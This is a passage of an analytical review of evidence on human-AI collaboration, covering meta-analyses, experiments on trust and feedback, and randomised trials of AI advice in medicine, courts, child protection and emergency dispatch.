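The researchers began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. A search agent then collected every paper that cited an accepted paper or appeared in its references. This search had produced 15,495 records by 26 October 2026. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent found and read the full papers, accepted 420, and extracted the averages, spreads and sample sizes for a statistical model to pool. The cycle repeats on a schedule, and each newly accepted paper becomes a starting point for the next search.

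The table compares the two meta-analyses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes that included the AI alone | 370 of 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

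The two sets of papers hardly overlap, so the pattern does not depend on a few unusual experiments. The shortfall is larger in 2026, but the two intervals mostly overlap, so this is weak evidence that pairs are getting worse. Without eight outliers among the 54 experiments, the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20.

The gain of 0.53 and the shortfall of 0.35 come mostly from different experiments, because fewer than one in ten effect sizes included results for the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make the shortfall look more typical than it is.

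The most encouraging result of the 2024 analysis was that it found complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, in cases where people were stronger than the AI. That result has not clearly carried over to generative AI. In the new analysis, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger, which is where beating people alone amounts to complementarity.

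The 2026 averages also combine decisions with creation tasks such as writing, and accuracy with creative quality and speed. Mixing the tasks matters because, in the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs scored 0.27 below the better party on decisions but 0.19 above it on creation tasks, although the gain on creation could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign for completion times, so that a positive g always means better performance. A human-AI pair that decides faster but no more accurately counts as an improvement. Compared with the AI alone, however, the pair would nearly always do worse on speed, because a person who reads the AI's output must finish after it. An average that mixes speed and accuracy cannot show whether better decisions were worth the extra time.

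The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full reading and data extraction. An agent built on another company's model checked 30 more at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. It disagreed with decisions on full papers where it could not get the text.

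These samples are small. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. The screening agent also rejected about 13,000 records, and if 1% of them belonged in the analysis, it is missing about 130 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks a "sanity check" and warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

Publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, casts more doubt on the gains over people alone than on the shortfalls against the better party. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which would happen if small experiments with disappointing results stayed unpublished. The true average gain may therefore be lower than either figure, although a standard method for filling in missing experiments added none in the 2026 meta-analysis. Neither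 meta-analysis found a significant pattern of this kind in the comparison with the better party, and publication bias would make pairs look better than they are, so it would understate the shortfalls.

Neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital or firm, because between 93% and 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments (heterogeneity) rather than chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, which fits Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to give them separate roles. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such patterns without adjusting for the number of tests, and tasks that divide easily may suit human-AI pairs for other reasons.

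### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They went back to all 74 studies. In a typical one, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice. Only ten studies included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after they decide.

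The table compares the human-AI pairs in these studies with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. The last two rows cover only experiments with explanations.

| Design | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

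This is the strongest argument against the pessimistic reading of the meta-analyses, and it has a plausible mechanism. An explanation shows what the AI relied on and feedback shows whether it was right, so a person who gets both could learn over many cases which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

But these are correlations across studies, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AIs. The 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI were about equally accurate and explanations did not help. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time controlling for one other feature of the studies, and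 the effects kept the same direction, but ten studies are too few to rule out that a combination of other differences explains the effects.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned outcome feedback and explanations. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Feedback made people rely more on the AI, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.05 in the other, where the difference could be due to chance. Explanations did not reliably help, and combining them with feedback had no detectable added benefit.

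Feedback also made people's use of the advice more extreme. The share of revisions that overshot the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People tended to go against the AI after relying on it for a prediction where their own first guess would have been better.

This is better evidence about cause and effect than Berger and colleagues' correlations, and it is less encouraging. But participants saw only 12 couples, and whether one couple wants a second date is a poor guide to whether the AI's probability was sensible. Feedback may work better over hundreds of cases, or on tasks where errors are easier to recognise.

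Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that feedback had a larger effect on reliance. Participants discussed science and reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. With feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot to trust.

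Even with feedback, the learning was incomplete. In one experiment, a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time on a fifth question, which the researchers had chosen because people were unsure of the answer.

People also get no practice at telling a chatbot's good advice from its bad when it is always right or always wrong, and complementarity requires that skill.

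### What participants did not know

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) raises the more basic objection that an experiment cannot show that people decided badly unless it gave them enough information to work out the best decision.

Suppose participants see alarms from the invented program for detecting bleeds. About 15% of its alarms are right if 1% of patients have a bleed, but 67% are right if 10% have one. Even a perfect reasoner could not tell how seriously to take an alarm without knowing how common bleeds are. Participants also need to know how the researchers will weigh a missed bleed against a false alarm.

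Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the right answer in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Another four did not report enough detail to tell.

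Only seven of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. In the speed-dating experiments, Ahn and colleagues paid people according to their squared error, which rewards an honest probability, but their main measure was absolute error, which rewards extreme predictions. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, predicting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for predicting 100%. The expected absolute error is 0.42 for predicting 70% and 0.30 for predicting 100%, so the honest prediction scores worse. Ahn and colleagues also ran their analysis with squared error, but researchers who don't could mistake good decisions for bad ones.

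The pooled comparisons hold despite this objection. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and those with it are more accurate, the AI caused the improvement whatever the participants knew. The human-AI pairs in the meta-analyses also did perform worse than the better of the two working alone. Hullman and colleagues' argument weakens the claim that bias caused this shortfall, because some participants may have used their limited information sensibly, but it does not establish that better information would have eliminated the shortfall.

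A hospital that has just bought an AI program may not know how accurate it is on its own patients, so its doctors may not know either. An experiment that doesn't tell participants how accurate the AI is tests their reasoning poorly, but it may still be a fair guide to what people will do at work.

### Reviews of clinical studies

In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Very few of them can show whether a language model helps a clinician. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, and found only ten that met their criteria.

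Those ten studies measured different things, so each of Wang and colleagues' averages combines two or three studies. Clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to reach the right answer, but the estimate is almost useless because its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. Their combined scores for diagnosis and management were 4.9 percentage points higher. That average gain is statistically significant, but the result of a new study could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time overall. Their written records improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

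*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pools five randomised trials, four of them on chest X-rays. The average gain in accuracy was 0.18 on a scale almost identical to Hedges' g, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.362. Without the trial that had the largest effect, the gain falls to 0.14 and could be due to chance. The review is also inconsistent: its breakdown by specialty adds up to six trials, and it gives 0.562 both as the largest effect in any one trial and as the average of three chest X-ray trials, which is possible only if all three had the same result.

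The third, larger analysis is by Liu and colleagues, who examined 52 clinical studies using reliability analysis, an engineering method for studying how often systems fail. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Fitton, 2025) reproduces their abstract. They found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, that full complementarity is rare, and that junior clinicians benefit more than senior ones. This agrees with both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses.

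All three clinical reviews found signs of augmentation, but the size and certainty of the gain vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. The effect on time also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving, but *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which people with AI screened cancer patients for trials much faster than people who reviewed the charts by hand, and just as accurately.

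Results also depend on what resources the clinicians without AI can use. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that doctors listed the right kidney diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases alone and 57.5% with AI, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The doctors working without AI had no other resources to consult. Goh and colleagues let both groups use their normal resources and found a gain of only two points with AI. A review that includes many experiments without such resources will overstate how much AI helps in clinics where doctors can look things up.

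The choice of patients matters too. Three of the five decision-support trials randomised thousands of patients, whereas experimenters who write test cases often pick difficult ones. Doctors make fewer mistakes on ordinary patients, so there is less for advice to correct and the average gain in those trials should be smaller.

Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they answered before seeing the output. This seems to count against the answer-first protocol, but the result may depend on how good the AI was. If seeing the advice early makes clinicians follow it more often, early advice should help when the AI is better than they are and could hurt when the AI is worse. Everett and colleagues' randomised comparison of the two orders did not settle the question.

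## Randomised trials in hospitals, courts and child protection

When people use AI advice in their ordinary work, researchers can measure deaths, injuries and time taken as well as accuracy. They usually show staff the advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Very few trials include a third group in which the AI decides alone, often because the law or medical ethics forbids it. The trials can therefore show whether staff do better with the advice than without it (augmentation), but rarely whether staff with the advice also do better than the AI alone (complementarity).

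Advice may lead someone to a different decision, or to the same decision sooner. Deciding sooner matters more when delay does more harm. A healthy woman loses almost nothing if a radiologist reads her mammogram a day later, but a person whose heart has stopped may die within minutes.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI based this on a risk score it gave each mammogram, and it also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

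*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026).

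The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. It is much weaker evidence that AI support prevents interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The clearer gains were in detection and workload. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial found 29% more cancers at screening and 44% less reading work. According to epocrates, standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. These figures imply that AI-supported screening caught about 80% of cancers.

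They also imply that AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between rounds. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Follow-up that ends at the next screening round can't distinguish between these two groups.

MASAI combined routing with advice, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the risk scores and how much from the marks. But it does show that a second radiologist's check of low-risk mammograms wasn't worth the time, because removing it did no detectable harm and freed up specialists, who are in short supply.

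### An AI second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' work. Each time a clinician finishes a key part of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reviews what she has written. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow mark offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert warns of a serious problem, and she must acknowledge it before going on. She can always keep her original decision. This is an answer-first protocol, because the tool comments only on what she has already entered.

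From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the trial started, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The first group handled 20,589 of the visits in the study, and the second handled 18,990. For the second group, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its alerts without showing them.

The first month was for learning the tool and fixing faults. The main results cover the period from 1 March, when Penda also began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Colleagues explained how to use it well, and each clinician learned how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her peers.

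Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians rated the quality of care using the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported effects imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. On these figures, Penda avoided about one diagnostic error and 1.3 treatment errors for each extra hour of clinicians' time. Many clinics would accept that trade-off if the errors were real and the queue was short.

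The coaching seems to have mattered a lot. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Later, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group, whose clinicians could not see the alerts. But only clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the study measures the combined effect of the two.

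Penda's reviewers judged that two patients' deaths might have been preventable if their clinicians had seen the tool's red alerts and acted on them. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The clinician did not have access to the tool, which recorded several red alerts in the background without showing them. The other was an infant with low oxygen. That clinician had access, but the visit took place in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear.

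### Better notes or better care?

The raters in Korom and colleagues' study saw only the notes. The tool prompts users to add missing details, and by the end of the study its users wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A fuller note can make care look better even if the treatment is the same. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

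Patients reported no clear difference in recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients. Patients' opinions can also be misleading, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

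*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers examined 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. For 491 patients, the physician later compared the worker's two plans, presented in random order and without labels.

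After the feedback, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes and the prescriptions in 54%, and they overwhelmingly said it had helped. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

Laboratory tests supported the physicians who had met the patients. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infection that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they detected.

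The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of all recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, so their main problem was what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

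A physician's plan is not always right, and the model's advice may have been better in some cases. Still, the Nigerian results make the fall in errors at Penda less convincing, because ratings of notes can improve without any improvement in decisions.

Penda's second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Experts then reviewed the patients' outcomes and decided whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

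| | First Penda study | Second Penda trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Extra coaching to act on alerts | Yes, from March | No |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without |
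| Median visit with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though this could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool.

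The trial also provides rare evidence on reliance in live care. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since few of the alerts were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been under-reliance.

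Coaching may explain both the larger effect and the longer visits in the first study. Acting on more alerts takes more time but brings more of the benefit. The second trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may already have learned from the tool, which would have made its two groups more alike.

### A judge's bail decisions

When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed an offence or missed a court date if released.

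Imai and colleagues ran a field experiment in Wisconsin to test whether risk scores help a judge decide whom to release before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first of its kind. The judge received risk scores and a recommendation based on them in randomly selected cases, and decided without them in the rest.

Random assignment partly solves the problem of missing evidence, which is that nobody knows which detained people would have offended if released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 700 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, and sees a score for only one group. Of those released, 140 offend in the group without the score and 120 in the group with it. Because people were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would offend if released. With the score, the judge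 must therefore have detained about 20 more of these people, and about 20 fewer who would not have offended. That makes about 40 more right decisions.

The AI alone is harder to assess, because it would release some people whom the judge detained. Without further assumptions, researchers can calculate only a range for its accuracy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the judge alone, the judge with the recommendations, and the recommendations alone in this way. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have been worse than letting the judge decide.

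The trial did not find that the score improved the judge's decisions, and the judge was right not to defer to it. However, the trial covered only one judge, and it counted a decision as right or wrong according to how the person would have behaved after release. A judge may also care about how detention affects someone's job or family. The score could do little to speed up decisions, since the hearing determines when the judge must decide.

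### Which families to investigate

Child-protection workers have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they can't visit every family. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to make these decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that randomly selected families for whom the teams could consult an algorithm. The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years.

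The score summarised records that the workers could already look up, mainly the family's past contact with child protection, and did not take the new allegation into account. Workers could ignore the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

Grimon and Mills then looked for signs of harm in hospital records from the whole state. Children whose families had been eligible for a score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An earlier abstract had put the reduction at 29%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which just reached significance. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine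 them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results. The evidence of benefit is encouraging but not conclusive.

The teams investigated more of the children who were suffering harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Their discussions took about as long as before, but their notes suggest that they spent more of that time on things the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently.

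The algorithm seems to have helped the workers, perhaps by sparing them the work of piecing together a family's history, even though their decisions did not closely follow its scores. Most experiments on advice would miss a benefit like this because they measure it only in cases where the person adopts the AI's answer.

The score may also have made decisions fairer. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other children with similar scores, but the two rates were similar when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

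In a second trial, a risk score changed decisions more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities grew. The fall is hard to interpret, though, because a child in foster care is no longer at home to be the subject of a new report. The hospital records that Grimon and Mills used are less affected by this problem.

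### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

Emergency dispatchers have even less time. If a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher needs to immediately send help and explain how to give chest compressions. In Copenhagen, software analysed live calls and estimated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the probability passed a threshold, the software could put an alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, decided whether to act on the alert.

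Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied emergency calls on which machine-learning software suspected a cardiac arrest. They randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert. After they excluded false alarms and other ineligible calls, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

The software's alert had no clear effect on whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest or how quickly they did so. They recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software needed only 1.4. Dispatchers with the alert recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those without it.

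However, the trial had little chance of finding a large effect. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a 10-percentage-point improvement, but dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of these cardiac arrests. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

Dispatchers also had a good reason to hesitate. About 82% of the alerts were false alarms, so listening for a few more seconds might have seemed worthwhile. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised.

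By the threshold rule, obeying every alert makes sense if missing a cardiac arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless response. Many people would think it is, because a missed arrest can be fatal. Obeying would also have saved about 20 seconds on the arrests that dispatchers did recognise. The extra responses would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, which matters more in a city where other patients are already waiting for an ambulance.

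### Faster treatment for strokes and heart attacks

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove it with a tube inserted at the groin, a procedure called thrombectomy, which works better the sooner it happens. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software that looks for these blockages on scans. Within about five minutes of a scan, the software alerts the whole stroke team on their phones, and they can view the images and message each other in the same app. The doctors decide whether to operate.

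The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the software and switch it on one after another. They randomised the order for three of the four Houston-area hospitals and left the academic hospital until last because it needed more time to prepare. The trial covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the switch and 103 after.

With the software, the median time from arrival to the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment, patients reached the procedure 11.2 minutes sooner, with a true gain probably between 4 and 18 minutes. Treatment times did not improve steadily within either period, so a general trend towards faster care is unlikely to explain the gain.

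The trial's design allowed it to measure how soon patients had the procedure, but not whether the alerts changed who had it. The trial also could not separate the effect of the AI from that of the messaging app. Doctors may have moved faster because the app let them agree on a plan in one place, or because they knew colleagues could see how long they were taking.

Three months later, 42% of patients with the software and 32% without it could live independently, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. An 11-minute gain is unlikely to explain most of that drop, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not account for it. They point out that fewer of the later patients had a blocked internal carotid artery or serious bleeding after the procedure, though these differences could also be due to chance.

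A larger trial, with 43,234 patients, found a similar time saving for heart attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that Lin and colleagues tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and alerts doctors to a severe type of heart attack. Among emergency department patients, the median time from arrival to opening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without them.

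Both systems saved more time than the Copenhagen software, perhaps because they addressed a different source of delay. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher was already listening to the call when the alert appeared, so it could save only seconds. In a hospital, a scan or ECG may wait until the right doctor sees it, and then several teams have to prepare. An early alert can save many minutes even if the doctor and teams would have made the same decisions without it.

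### Warnings about patients at risk

The strongest result on survival comes from a different ECG trial by Lin and colleagues, published in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an AI that estimated patients' risk of death from their ECGs and sent the responsible physician a report, with a warning if the risk was high. The researchers randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with AI reports and 4.3% in the group without them, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients.

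Most of the benefit was among patients whom the AI classed as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Their risk of death was 31% lower with the warnings. The cardiovascular review reports that 0.2% of high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with the warnings and 2.4% without. The result for deaths from all causes is more believable than this twelvefold difference, which is surprisingly large for a message that recommends no particular treatment. Several authors also declared that they benefit financially from the system.

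A warning can save lives only if it changes what someone does. Another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an AI for identifying hospital patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. The natural next step is an ultrasound of the heart, but about the same share of patients had one in the AI group (17.1%) as in the other group (17.3%). The death rates were also almost the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%. The AI may have been accurate, but there is no sign in the trial that doctors acted on its findings.

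Early treatment also matters in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection whose signs doctors can overlook. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies published up to December 2021 and estimated that automated alerts cut the risk of death by 29%. Only six of the studies were randomised, and the analysis used the other 30 to form a starting estimate, which it then updated with the results of those six. The benefit appeared smaller in intensive care and could be due to chance there. Intensive care staff watch patients closely, so an alert is less likely to give them new information.

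*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. Hospitals that introduce alerts often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so comparing death rates before and after can overstate the alerts' effect.

One way to avoid this is to run the alert everywhere but hide it from some staff. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes this design for the SCREEN trial. The software calculates an alert from a few simple signs on all 45 wards, and every two months staff on five more wards start to see it. The trial planned to include 65,250 patients because detecting a modest change in deaths requires a large sample. Agweyu and colleagues say a primary care trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths might need more than 100,000.

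### What the AI would have done alone

Researchers can sometimes work out how well the AI would have performed alone, even if it never made the decisions. To do this, they need a record of its recommendation in every case and an outcome that does not depend on what the person decided.

The cardiac arrest trial had both, because a national registry recorded arrests whether or not the dispatcher had recognised them. Across all the calls the software processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only 18% of its alarms were correct, compared with 56% of the dispatchers'. Which did better depends on how bad a missed arrest is compared with a needless response.

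At Penda, the AI reviewed what the clinician had asked, found and written, so its performance depended on the clinician's and it gave no independent verdict to compare. The stroke software could find a blockage, but a doctor had to judge whether the patient would benefit from an operation. In cases like these, an AI-only group would need a different system that could carry out the whole task.

Child protection raises the same difficulty as the courts, because an investigation may change what happens to the child. Grimon and Mills say they could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so they used data from the trial to estimate how well it might have done, and whether forcing workers to investigate high-scoring children would have helped. They conclude that workers using the algorithm probably did better than it would have alone, and so claim complementarity.

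That conclusion depends on estimates of what would have happened to children under decisions nobody made. The algorithm was also easy to outperform because it did not take the new allegation into account. It could have given a low score to a child with no history whose teacher had just reported sexual abuse. State law requires an investigation in such a case, and any worker who read the report would have known to order one.

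## Records of advice in daily use, and who is blamed

Court files, hospital logs and hotline records cover years of ordinary work, whereas most trials of advice last months and the researchers decide beforehand what the staff will see. The records sometimes include events that no ethics board would let a researcher arrange, such as a fault that shows child-protection workers the wrong risk scores. They also show how people use advice when their own careers depend on the result.

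These records are limited because nobody assigned the advice at random, and a person who overrode a warning may have had a good reason that the record leaves out. Decisions can also prevent researchers from observing outcomes, as detention did in the Wisconsin bail trial. A researcher who looked only at released defendants would test the algorithm on people a judge had already thought safe.

### Overrides in court

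In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges. Offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to custody were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who scored just too high, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

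The scores shifted jail time from low-risk to high-risk people without changing the total, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

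Many of these lenient overrides may have reflected the judges' values rather than poor predictions. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. An evaluator who counted only reoffending would call this leniency a mistake. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict obedience to the advice would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

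Bail is a cleaner test where the law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city with such a law. Judges there overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and more than half of its recommendations to detain them, for an overall override rate of 18%.

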